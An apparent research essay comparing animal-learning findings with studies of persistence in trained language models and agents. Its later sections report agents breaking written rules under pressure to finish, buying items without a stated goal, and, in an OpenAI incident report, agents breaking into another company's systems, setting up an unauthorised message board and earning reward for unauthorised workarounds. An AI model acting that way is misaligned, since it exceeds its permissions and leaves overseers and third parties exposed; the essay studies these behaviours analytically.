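Rats that had pressed a stiff lever for food later persisted more in an unrewarded runway than rats that had pressed a light one. A language model would show the same effect if training rewarded it for long or repeated work in one domain, such as mathematics, and it then worked longer in an unrelated domain, such as contract law, where longer work had never been rewarded. Testing this would require a control model that earned the same rewards in training for less work. Otherwise, the change could come from the extra reward or from training of any kind. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* found that models get better at mathematics, and at operating software through its screen, even when training gives them no reward.

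No one appears to have published this experiment. But many researchers have measured how much a model writes outside the domain it trained on, usually because they wanted answers that were more accurate or took less compute. Length is a rough measure of effort, but it is the one most of these studies report.

### Longer reasoning

The largest increases come from imitation. In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested LIMO, a version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct trained to imitate long solutions to 817 mathematics problems. The solutions include passages that check and correct earlier steps. They also tested s1.1, which was trained on long solutions to 1,000 problems, most of them mathematical. To test whether the problems or the length of the solutions mattered, they had a different model shorten the s1.1 solutions to about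 419 tokens each and trained another copy on those. The table shows the average number of tokens per answer.

| Test | Original model | LIMO | s1.1, long solutions | s1.1, short solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 414 | 2,303 | 3,854 | 208 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 443 | 3,990 | 4,318 | 312 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 683 | 2,710 | 2,971 | 529 |
| CRUX (predicting what programs do) | 167 | 2,390 | 2,359 | 307 |
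| HumanEval (writing short programs) | 173 | 228 | 295 | 226 |

LIMO's training contained only mathematics, yet its answers to logic questions became more than five times as long, and its accuracy on them rose from 65.4 to 73.1 per cent. Training on short solutions to the s1.1 problems reduced both length and accuracy on LogiQA. So the length of the training solutions carried over to logic questions, and the problems alone did not produce the longer answers.

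None of this training involved reward, so a way of working can spread between domains without effort gaining reward value. Longer answers in other domains are therefore not enough to show learned industriousness.

Zhou's team also examined models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics with outcome rewards, and the results were more mixed. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average answer to a competition problem shrank from 1,291 tokens to 535, while answers to LogiQA grew from 673 to 1,277 and answers to GPQA from 794 to 1,124. In a larger general model, answers to LogiQA hardly changed in length (531 to 536) and programs for HumanEval shrank from 494 to 201. The shorter mathematics answers count against a habit of working longer, which should have appeared first in the subject used for training.

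Before this kind of training, models often fail to stop writing, which may be part of the explanation. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers. Before training, a quarter of its answers to a set of open-ended requests ran to the 4,096-token limit, compared with 3 per cent afterwards. The mean length therefore fell from 1,444 tokens to 861, even though the median rose from 613 to 734. On a second set of requests the median fell from 668 to about 440, and on mathematics it changed little. The share of HumanEval problems that the model solved rose from 58.5 to 82.9 per cent, although its training included almost no programming. Training on mathematics therefore helped the model with code, but did not give it a general tendency to write more.

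*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on one domain at a time made answers longer in mathematics and science but shorter in programming, logic and questions about tables. This is expected if training settles on whatever length earns the most reward in each domain. Training on other domains may also have affected the length of logic answers, which shrank steadily when the model trained on logic alone but first grew and then shrank when it trained on all the domains together.

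Self-checking may spread more easily than length. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) counts self-checking phrases in the output of models trained on a single problem. These models generally used such phrases more often than models with broader training, and the kind of checking depended on the problem. Training on a number theory problem, for example, produced a good deal of re-evaluation. In physics and chemistry, the models tended to write programs to validate their results, whereas in mathematics they mostly wrote programs to reach the answer. Phrase counts measure how often a model mentions checking, which may differ from how much it checks.

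### Shorter reasoning

Training can also teach a model to finish sooner, and this seems to carry over to other tasks more reliably. *Leash* (2025) reports that training on mathematics problems with a length penalty shortened answers to exam questions in science and other subjects by 16.9 per cent, while accuracy rose by 1.3 points. A tighter limit shortened them by about 29 per cent but slightly reduced accuracy. In *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization* (2025), training models to prefer short mathematical solutions cut the length of their answers on a broad exam by over 55 per cent in one model and over 70 per cent in a smaller one. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) finds a similar effect on open-ended requests. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) finds it in common-sense questions, programming and long-document tasks, and reports that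 the models also did less redundant checking.

Eisenberger's theory predicts something like this, because rewarding easy work should make low effort more attractive. A simpler explanation is that the penalty directly rewarded brevity and the models learned a brief style. That would also explain why outcome rewards affect length less consistently, since they favour long work only where it leads to more correct answers.

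A prompt can control how much effort a model makes, even on kinds of tasks it wasn't trained on this way. The method in *e1* (2025) puts an effort setting in the prompt and trains the model on mathematics until its answers respond to the setting. Afterwards, a higher setting also produced longer and generally more accurate answers in other domains, including questions from a law school admission test. The same weights can therefore look industrious or lazy depending on the prompt. This resembles Eisenberger's discrimination training, in which students worked harder for the person who had demanded more of them.

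### Training on problems with missing premises

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, rewarded models for stopping when a problem had no answer. They mixed sound problems, most of them mathematical, with versions that lacked a necessary fact. A model earned 1 point for solving a sound problem or declining a flawed one, 0 for a wrong answer, and minus 1 for declining a sound problem. The reward did not depend on length, whereas a length penalty lowers the reward for every long answer.

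The training made both models decline more of the flawed questions, including some about history, graduate-level science and medical diagnosis. Across all the flawed questions, one model's rate of declining rose from 21.1 to 63.6 per cent, and the other's from 18.6 to 52.7 per cent. The results on 450 hard mathematics problems that did have answers were more surprising.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
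|---|---|---|
| Solved within eight tries | 86.44% → 86.89% | 76.67% → 77.78% |
| Average length in tokens | 44,000 → 34,800 | 25,300 → 24,400 |
| Change in unproductive hesitation | −40.0% | −27.8% |

The gains in success are only two problems for the first model and five for the second, so the safest conclusion is that success did not fall. The first model used about a fifth less reasoning to reach its result. Another language model counted the hesitations, using one solution per problem. The models had learned to stop where more work could not help, but they also worked less on problems where it could have. LIMO's long answers show the opposite habit, continuing to work, carrying over from mathematics to logic. Both habits therefore seem able to carry over to problems on which training never rewarded them.

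The evidence that stopping carries over is weaker than the evidence that continuing does. The hard problems were still mathematics, and each model was trained only once. The comparison is with the models before training, so reinforcement learning on sound problems alone might have caused some of the shortening. Training also cut off the DeepSeek model's answers at 16,384 tokens, so longer answers earned no reward. The update divided each answer's contribution by its length, which favours short successes.

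Training a model to stop on some questions can also make it stop on questions it should answer. Gu's team built a stricter version that makes the model judge whether a question is answerable before working on it, and the DeepSeek model then answered only 92.4 per cent of answerable questions, down from 100 per cent. Tong and colleagues found a smaller drop when they rewarded a model for asking, conditioning or abstaining. It did as well as a model rewarded only for correct answers on a broad set of solvable tasks (59.0 each) and slightly worse on university science problems (53.7 against 56.0). *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that simply giving partial reward for falling back makes training brittle, though a reshaped version of the reward taught models to fall back selectively.

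### Recovering from errors and trying again

Few studies have looked at repeated attempts, as distinct from long answers. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B to imitate a stronger model's recorded sessions at a computer's command line. They used the same 59,407 sessions for every version, but cut them off after roughly 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. The higher limits kept more of the late stages, where the stronger model had to recover from earlier errors.

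One test task was to modernise an old Fortran program, which always fails to build at first. The version trained with the shortest sessions succeeded in two of eight attempts, the next two versions in three each, and the version with the longest sessions in seven. Dang and colleagues argue that the last version also persists too much on tasks that other versions already solve. On a text-editing task, for example, it succeeded in three of eight attempts and took 23.1 steps on average, whereas the 8,000-token version succeeded in five and took 13.0 steps.

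That example is weak evidence of over-persistence. By the researchers' own standard, a difference of two successes in eight could be chance, and the version with the shortest sessions took even more steps on the same task (28.3). Better evidence is that successful runs took 10.8 steps in the 12,000-token version and 12.7 in the 16,000-token version, while the number of successes barely changed. Part of that increase may come from the two versions succeeding on different tasks, some of which need long runs.

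Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on mathematics questions, allowing it several attempts at each and giving feedback after each wrong one. When tested, the model's accuracy rose from 45.6 to 52.5 per cent with a second attempt. A similar model trained with a single attempt per question improved by less than a point, from 42.3 to 43.2 per cent. The first model therefore made better use of a second attempt, but because the testers set the number of attempts, the experiment doesn't show whether it would have chosen to try again. Nor does it show whether the model would make better use of a second attempt outside mathematics.

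### More effort or better skill?

More effort and better skill can raise a score by exactly the same amount. Suppose a model makes n separate tries at a problem and each succeeds with probability s. It solves the problem with probability

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

If each try has a probability s of 0.2 of succeeding, a model that makes up to three tries solves 49 per cent of problems. Allowing six tries raises this to 74 per cent, but so does raising s to 0.36 with three tries. To tell these two changes apart, researchers have to count the tries and measure how often each one succeeds.

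The improvement on Dang's Fortran task looks like a gain in skill. The version that succeeded seven times took 12.9 steps on average, while the two that succeeded three times took 15.5 and 11.6, so the extra successes did not come simply from working longer. Yin's model also fits this explanation, since it got much better at programming without any general increase in length.

Another possibility is that training changes which approach a model chooses. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, treat an answer as the choice of a strategy followed by its execution, and work out how training changes the choice on new questions. In their simplified model, when there is a single training question, the result is

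π_new(z | x′) ∝ π_old(z | x′) × [π_new(z | x) / π_old(z | x)]ᶜ.

Here z is a strategy, x is the training question and x′ is a new question. The π terms are the probabilities of choosing z before and after training, and c measures how much the model's internal representations of the two questions overlap.

We can treat trying again as a strategy whose only alternative is stopping. Suppose the chance of trying again starts at 20 per cent on both a mathematics problem and a legal question, and training on the mathematics problem raises the chance there to 80 per cent. If the overlap c is 1, the chance on the legal question also rises to 80 per cent. It rises to 50 per cent if c is 0.5, stays at 20 per cent if c is 0, and falls to about 6 per cent if c is −0.5. Persistence could therefore spread between tasks because the model represents them similarly, even if effort has not become more attractive.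 It could spread just as easily to tasks where it does harm.

Experiments in the same paper suggest that the overlap is hard to predict. Training on the same 48,000 mathematics problems had opposite effects on a Qwen model and a Gemma model on many tests outside mathematics. The Qwen model also used fewer different strategies across a set of answers to one question, with the average falling from 3.24 to 2.66. Such a model might try again more often but with less variety.

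*From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports that self-reflection corresponds to a very similar pattern of internal activity in science and mathematics questions. Adding the science pattern while a model did mathematics improved its performance about as much as adding the mathematics pattern. This gives different tasks something in common, as the sensation of effort does in Eisenberger's theory. But the theory also requires reward to change the value of that common element, and the finding does not show whether it does.

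Other results suggest that much of the work models display is habit. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) finds that how often a model reflects on its reasoning does not reliably track how hard the problem is, whereas a skilled worker would check more where mistakes were more likely. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added a reward for length to the reward for correct answers in mathematics. Reasoning got longer, but late in training the extra length tended to come with more repetition of the same steps. This is the most direct attempt to reward long work, and it suggests that a model can meet a demand for length without working harder in any useful sense. The researchers did not test whether the habit spread to other domains.

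A model's written reasoning may not affect its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short at successive points and checked whether its answer became less likely. After reinforcement learning, the answer depended less on the reasoning in 19 of 40 tasks. On tasks where this dependence was low after training, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. A longer response on such tasks is not evidence that the model did more work on the problem.

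### Two copies with the same rewards

None of these studies gives equal rewards to a model that has to work hard for them and one that does not. The closest to such a matched design comes from research on learned helplessness, the opposite of industriousness. In 1967 Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave pairs of dogs identical series of electric shocks. One dog in each pair could end a shock by pressing a panel, while its yoked partner's panel did nothing. The next day, most of the yoked dogs failed to learn that jumping a low barrier would end the shocks. Seligman and Maier concluded that these dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. In 2016 they argued instead that passivity is the default response to such shocks and that the dogs with control had learned to overcome it.

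Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, repeated the design with copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. The copies played a game in which they chose A or B twice. One copy earned a reward nine times in ten for choosing B and then A, and one time in ten for any other sequence. The yoked copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it chose. Either copy lost 0.2 points whenever it chose B first, a penalty that represented the effort of pressing the panel. After 64 updates, both copies learned a version of the game with new symbols, where the rewarded sequence could be any of the four.

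The copy with control learned faster. Its expected reward, averaged over the new training, rose by 4.02 percentage points more than its partner's (95 per cent interval 2.76 to 5.16), and the difference was positive in all eight pairs. Both copies ended at the same level, near the maximum.

Schulz added copies that had received no rewards, to find out whether control had helped one copy or lack of control had harmed the other. This comparison used newly trained starting models. The copies with control gained 3.81 points more than the unrewarded ones, and the yoked copies gained 0.56 points more than the unrewarded ones, with an interval from −0.22 to 1.50. So control helped, and there was little sign of helplessness in the yoked copies.

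The two copies had also practised different choices, since the one with control chose B and then A in almost every game. Copies that practised the same choices without the rewards gained 3.35 points over the unrewarded copies, so practice could account for most of the benefit. A second experiment removed this difference by training both copies on identical sequences of choices, fixed in advance. Both received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards consistently followed a particular sequence. That copy learned a quite different three-step task faster, by 8.67 points (7.71 to 9.45), in all 16 pairs.

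These results concern how fast the copies learned, not how long they persisted after repeated failure, which Schulz did not measure. In the first eight pairs, the copies with control gained at least 3.27 points more on every target, including the two that never required an initial sacrifice, so they had not simply become more willing to make sacrifices for a reward. Any effect on persistence could even be negative, since a model that learns faster might also lose an unrewarded habit sooner.

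The yoked design would still suit a test of learned industriousness, and two copies of a model start out identical, unlike two animals in a pair. Both copies could train on mathematics problems with a checker and several tries at each problem. One copy's problems would take a long derivation per try, and the other's only a few lines. The researchers would choose problems on which both copies failed equally often before succeeding, and match the number of successes in each group of attempts, because that number affects the size of the update. The copies would then differ in how much work each try took, as the rats with stiff and light levers did.

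Next, the researchers would fix the weights and have both copies search a large set of unlabelled legal documents for a particular clause, letting them stop at any point. Each unopened document would be equally likely to contain the clause, so better reasoning could not improve the odds. The researchers would count the different documents each copy opened before stopping, which would exclude the repetition that He and colleagues saw. They would also test both copies on ordinary legal questions to see whether one had become more skilled. If the copy that had done the longer derivations opened more documents, better skill could not explain the difference, but a learned expectation that long work is rewarded still could.

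## Do trained agents keep going when the goal is changed or cannot be reached?

A rat that keeps running down a runway that no longer has food would still eat food if it found any, so its running doesn't show whether it is trying to get food or just runs whenever it is in a runway. Psychologists can tell which by making the food worthless to the rat and seeing whether it still works for it, a procedure called outcome devaluation. In extinction, by contrast, the rat still wants the food but stops receiving it.

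A language agent can face something like either situation. Its user may change the task, so the outcome the agent was working towards no longer matters, or the outcome may still matter but be impossible to reach.

### Outcome devaluation in rats

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and also gave them another type for free. They then taught some rats to dislike the food they had worked for, and the others to dislike the free food. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) explain that the dislike came from injections of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill.

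The rats then got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced food. Those that had come to dislike the food they had worked for pressed less than the others. Later tests showed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong, so a stronger aversion in one group does not explain the difference.

No food arrived during the test, so the rats could not learn directly that pressing now had a bad result. They had learned separately that the lever produced this food and that this food was now unpleasant, and they had to combine the two. If reward had only strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and pressing it, the illness should have made no difference, because it was never paired with pressing.

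Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it depends on the current value of its outcome, and a habit if it does not. Bouton (2021) points out in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that a rat with a habit keeps pressing a lever for pellets it would refuse to eat. A rat can be goal-directed in this narrow sense about one lever without having a unified goal that coordinates the rest of its behaviour.

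Long training can turn a goal-directed action into a habit. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits Adams with discovering that rats are sensitive to devaluation of the reward after moderate training but not after much longer training. Whether a habit forms also depends on the training procedure. Bouton describes rats that could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was on. They had not formed a habit even after about 1,050 rewarded presses, although other procedures produce one after about 360.

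Intermittent reward explained this. These rats earned pellets in only half of the tones. Bouton's laboratory trained another group that could earn at least one pellet in every tone, keeping the total number of rewards equal. That group formed a habit, while the rats with intermittent reward still pressed less once they disliked the pellets. The same thing happened with six-second tones, but when the signal was a lever sliding into the box, rats formed habits on both schedules. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once reward becomes predictable, and that uncertain reward keeps them attentive.

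A behaviour that is slow to extinguish need not be a habit. Intermittent reward makes an animal keep going when reward stops, but it can also keep the animal's behaviour sensitive to the reward's value. Habits also develop faster on interval schedules than on ratio schedules, and an agent trained on outcome rewards gets intermittent reward on something close to a ratio schedule. If agents resembled rats in this respect, we would expect them to keep going after failures but stop when the outcome lost its value.

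A single devaluation test can also mislead. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar solution. After the sugar was paired with illness, the rats performed the second action less than a control group did, but the first action just as much. In a second experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again before the test also performed the first action less. The first action therefore depended on the sugar's value, but the rats had to taste the sugar again to learn that its value had changed. An experimenter who tested only the first action, without the extra taste, would have mistaken it for a habit.

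Habits of this kind are hard to produce in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failures to do so, including failed replications of the only procedure that had seemed to create habits in healthy people through long training.

### Language agents without a task

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes a version of the experiment for language agents. Researchers would train an agent by rewarding its actions, then devalue the outcome, either by removing its reward without notice in a further phase or by telling the agent that the outcome no longer has value. The two methods test different abilities, because an agent that stops when told may have learned to obey such statements in general, which a rat cannot do. The paper also warns that an agent can solve a simple task in many ways, so its behaviour alone reveals little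 about how it works.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the closest existing test in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*. They took 400 moments from the middle of recorded sessions in ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, and replaced the task description at each moment with "xxxx". The agent could still see its earlier actions, the current situation and the available actions, and was told it could ask the user a question instead of acting. The table shows how often each model acted anyway, over ten responses per moment.

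| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |

Models acted much more often when the situation suggested an obvious next step. In ALFWorld, for example, the obvious next step for an agent that has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe is to open it. GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7 per cent of its responses at moments like this, but in only 28.9 per cent when it still had to choose an object or a destination. In ScienceWorld the figures were 60 and 2 per cent.

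This looks like habit, where the situation triggers the action regardless of the goal. But "xxxx" only hides the goal and doesn't remove the value of reaching it. A person who forgot an instruction while standing at a safe with a phone in their hand might reasonably guess the rest of the task. Some of the actions would also have made sense for almost any task.

Those excuses are weaker for purchases. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted 960 times in WebShop, and in 920 of those cases it wrote in its analysis that the requirements were missing. A language model used to classify the responses labelled all 920 actions as dependent on the missing details. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that nobody had stated a goal, but it inferred from the grey curtains it had just selected that the user wanted grey, and bought them.

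Liu and colleagues also ran complete sessions in which the task description was incomplete or contradictory from the start. The agents could get the full description by asking about the missing requirement, but in 82 per cent of 2,250 sessions they asked nothing. With the faulty description, GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate in ScienceWorld fell from 84 to 52 per cent. It had not asked in 59 of the 62 cases where it succeeded with the full description but failed with the faulty one. Proceeding without asking is harder to defend as a sensible guess here, because asking would have helped and the agent had no earlier actions of its own to guide it.

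### Old actions under new tasks

Another of their experiments is closer to devaluation because it gave the agent a complete new task that made the next recorded action wrong. Suppose the agent was shopping for something blue in the original session, and its next action was to select blue. If the new task is to shop for something red and everything else on the page stays the same, an agent guided by the task should select red.

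Liu and colleagues built 458 such cases and tested seven models before and after training them to imitate recorded sessions. They also trained one of the models, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. The table shows how often some of the models chose the old, unsuitable action before and after training.

| Model and training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
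|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, imitation | 0.6% → 14.3% | 0.6% → 6.6% | 7.4% → 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 2.6% → 42.9% | 0.0% → 16.3% | 0.1% → 19.5% |
| Ministral-8B, imitation | 6.0% → 55.0% | 2.2% → 33.1% | 4.9% → 22.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 1.4% → 21.1% | 0.5% → 10.2% | 10.0% → 8.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 1.4% → 12.6% | 0.5% → 2.6% | 10.0% → 34.8% |

Each of the seven models was trained by imitation separately in all three environments, and the rate rose in 20 of these 21 cases. Since imitation training involves no reward, sparse outcome reward is not needed to make an agent less responsive to its task. This unresponsiveness is therefore poor evidence for either learned industriousness or the partial reinforcement effect. Reinforcement learning also increased it, but the evidence for that comes from only one model. The two methods are also only roughly comparable,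 because they differed in the number of updates and the amount of data per update.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to predict a recorded action either from what the task requires or by continuing the sequence of actions so far. Both methods work in training because the earlier actions in each recording were aimed at the same task, so researchers can tell which one the model has learned only by changing the task. The same argument seems to apply to reinforcement learning. If an agent's earlier steps usually suit its task, continuing in the same direction will usually earn reward.

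Measurements inside the models fit this explanation. As training went on, the models gave less weight to the words of the task and more to the current observation when responding. Qwen3-8B still chose unsuitable actions more often as training continued, even when it learned from demonstrations that restated the task at the start of each step. In one case it correctly wrote that it had to put two phones in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. A rat that refuses a pellet but keeps pressing for more shows a similar gap between what it has learned about the outcome and what it does.

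Even after training, most responses did not repeat the old action. When Qwen3-8B trained on all three environments together, it chose the old action in 11 per cent of its WebShop responses and one known to be suitable in 78 per cent. Part of the rise may come from the models getting better at reproducing recorded actions in general. Although the paper calls the result "action persistence", no attempt had failed before the agent acted. The experiment therefore tests whether the agent's next step depends on the task, but not whether the agent keeps trying after a failure.

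Training can also make agents more responsive to the task. In one version of their reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues made some responses from below-average attempts less likely under both the original task and a similar one. This reduced the rate of old actions in WebShop from 34.8 to 28.4 per cent. In ALFWorld, it also raised success on unfamiliar types of task from 46.7 to 59.4 per cent, so ignoring the task had not been helping the agent.

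*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) changed the goal in the middle of a session, instructing agents first to minimise emissions and then to maximise profit. Most models did not follow the second goal perfectly, although the newer ones consistently recognised the change. In a longer version of the test, only GPT-5.1 consistently stopped drifting from the new goal within ten steps. Some models had drifted from the first goal while it still applied, so not all of their later mistakes came from attachment to it. The models differed so much that we can't say all language agents carry on with an old goal.

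### Tasks that no permitted action can complete

A goal can also stay the same but be impossible to reach. Training does little to teach an agent to stop in such cases, because a group of attempts that all fail produces no update. The agent's behavior then may depend a good deal on its instructions.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* with three office tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a written rule. The tasks were to shrink a store of records below a size limit when deleting everything the rules allowed would not be enough, to release software that lacked the required approval, and to send a partner a customer list that included people a privacy policy excluded. In each case the agent could instead stop and report the problem.

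In half of the runs without a user present, the researchers added a line telling the agent to see the task through. If it tried to stop before reaching the goal, an automatic message told it to keep going, up to six times. The table shows how often the agents broke a rule, with 48 runs per model in each condition.

| Model | Without the added pressure | With it |
|---|---|---|
| glm-4.7-flash | 47.9% | 79.2% |
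| gemma-4-31b | 33.3% | 72.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.4% | 54.2% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 0% | 27.1% |
| All four | 29.2% | 58.3% |

Each model had the same weights in both columns, so a difference in reward history cannot explain the rise. Past training could still explain why the models respond to such instructions, if it rewarded them for following instructions. The agents in the first column were also under some pressure to continue, because the software running them already included an instruction to keep working until the task was complete.

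More opportunities to break a rule could account for much of the increase, even if the pressure did not make agents more willing to break one at any given moment. An agent that stopped and reported the problem got up to six further chances to break a rule, and the messages ended early only if it reached the goal, which required breaking one. On the task with the size limit, gpt-5.6-luna went from no violations in 16 runs to 11 in 16. An agent with a fixed 15 per cent chance of breaking the rule at each of seven opportunities would do so in about 68 per cent of runs. With one opportunity per run, the same agent would have no violations in 16 runs about 7 per cent of the time.

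The same model never broke the rule about releasing software, with or without the pressure, so it did not simply finish whatever it was told to finish. Six reminders were not enough to make it break this rule, because of either the rule itself or the situation.

Lee and colleagues also added simulated users to the runs with extra pressure. The three models other than gpt-5.6-luna together broke rules in 68.8 per cent of runs with no user, 65.3 per cent with a user who said things like "I trust you. Keep going", and 41.7 per cent with a user who asked the agent to justify its last action. The rate was 47.2 per cent when a message said only that the user had not responded. For gpt-5.6-luna, the rate fell from 27.1 per cent with no user to 6.2 per cent even with the trusting user. Lee and colleagues emphasise the value of questioning, but much of the reduction may have come from the interruptions,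 or from an approval step that all the runs with users included.

On a separate set of hard but solvable optimisation problems, the pressure to finish raised the share of runs that produced a valid solution from 60 to 78.9 per cent. Developers therefore have a reason to want persistence, even though it does harm when a task has no acceptable solution.

Lee and colleagues caution that they created persistence with prompts, and they do not claim that it is the same as persistence created by training. A developer can remove a prompt and see the behaviour change at once, whereas a trained tendency would remain in the weights. The experiment shows how pressure to finish can affect an agent's behaviour, but it can't show whether sparse rewards produce a similar pressure.

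### Giving agents the option to quit

Perhaps agents carry on because nobody has told them that they can stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The instructions left out important information, so an agent could easily do damage by guessing. One version of the prompt did not mention quitting, a second said the agent could quit at any time, and a third listed situations in which it had to quit, such as when it could not rule out harm from any available action. Another language model scored each run for safety from 0 to 3.

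| Model | Quit when told it could | Quit when told when it must | Safety score with no mention of quitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 34.0% | 72.2% | 1.01 |
| GPT-4o | 29.9% | 57.6% | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6% | 18.8% | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.7% | 11.8% | 1.78 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.8% | 34.7% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.45 |

Averaged over all 12 models, the agents quit about 10 per cent of tasks when they were only given permission to quit and about 25 per cent when they were given explicit rules for quitting. Safety scores rose by 0.17 points with permission and 0.40 points with rules, while helpfulness hardly changed. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a "compulsion to act", which explicit instructions can overcome.

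The results support a tendency to keep going, but not a compulsion. GPT-5 almost never quit when permitted to, but it also had by far the highest safety score when the prompt did not mention quitting, so it may have found safer ways to carry out the tasks. Llama 3.1 8B quit just as rarely and had a much lower safety score, so a low quit rate can have different causes. The tasks were also risky and ambiguous, and many could be completed, so quitting was not always the right choice.

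Still, permission to stop made little difference on its own to most of the models. If training rewards only completed tasks, the model is never rewarded for stopping, and a sentence that permits stopping does not change what it has learned. Following a rule about when to quit, however, is a way of doing what the user asked. This would explain why the rules had more effect than the permission, but so would a general tendency to follow specific instructions more reliably than vague ones.

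### OpenAI's long-running agents

The experiments with prompts don't show how agents trained to be persistent behave when a task is impossible. The best evidence comes from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 on an incident in which agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into another company's systems. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI says its models rarely "gave up" on any of the test's tasks and often turned to forbidden methods as time went on.

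The test contained 898 tasks, and no model had solved 198 of them in OpenAI's evaluations. Some of these may have been impossible. During the test, agents that were supposed to work separately set up a message board without permission. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed there. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task.

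Agents with easier tasks had presumably finished before they needed a message board. The figures therefore fit the idea that agents try the intended methods first and switch to others when those fail. They also count against the idea that the agents were only repeating a learned response, as Skinner's pigeon did when it kept pecking the same disc, because the agents changed their methods while pursuing much the same outcome.

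Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to take part in the message board. This could happen even if repeated failure does not make an agent more determined, because an agent that works for longer has more chances to come across the board. Harder tasks also take longer, so the effects of difficulty and working time are hard to separate without comparing agents on the same task.

OpenAI's review of the model's training provides more direct evidence about reward history. OpenAI had unintentionally included some training tasks that were impossible by the intended means. In one, the agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not open, and it spent a long time looking for a solution. In others, the agent eventually found an unauthorised workaround and was rewarded for it. OpenAI reports that such probing became more common during one training run.

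Training under these conditions should strengthen persistence. A workaround turns an impossible task, which would teach the agent nothing, into one that it occasionally completes. If OpenAI's method resembles GRPO, it gives a lot of credit to such a rare success and to the failed tries that led up to it. An agent trained this way would probably learn to treat a task that looks impossible as one it has not yet found a way to complete. This is an inference from the update rule. OpenAI did not train a second model without the rewarded workarounds to see whether it would give up sooner.

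Some of what looks like determination may be forgetting. In its July 2026 account of the model that spent an hour looking for a way around a restriction, OpenAI also says that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember better made them follow their instructions for longer. An agent that has forgotten a limit may exceed it without being especially attached to the outcome. Liu and colleagues similarly found that training can weaken the influence of the task description, although in their experiments the agent still had the description.

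*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others. A simple account based on reward history does not easily explain this. If training rewards each agent for the score of its own attempt, it should weaken any behaviour that lowers that score, and an agent that had merely learned to persist should persist with its own task.

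The difficulty is smaller than it first appears, because many of the agents that took these risks gave up very little. They had little working time left or believed that they could no longer pass. Wijk and colleagues also describe a general inclination to help other agents, and OpenAI had trained its models to work together in settings where cooperation was rewarded. Past reward could therefore explain the sacrifices, but it would have to be reward for cooperating, and neither learned industriousness nor the partial reinforcement effect is about that.

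## If training history explains persistence, is there still reason to posit goals?

An observer who sees an agent keep trying, and knows nothing about its training, may reasonably suspect that it has a goal. The observer has less reason to suspect this after learning that training rewarded trying again. The more likely the agent would have been to persist without a goal, the weaker the reason is.

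### Explaining persistence away

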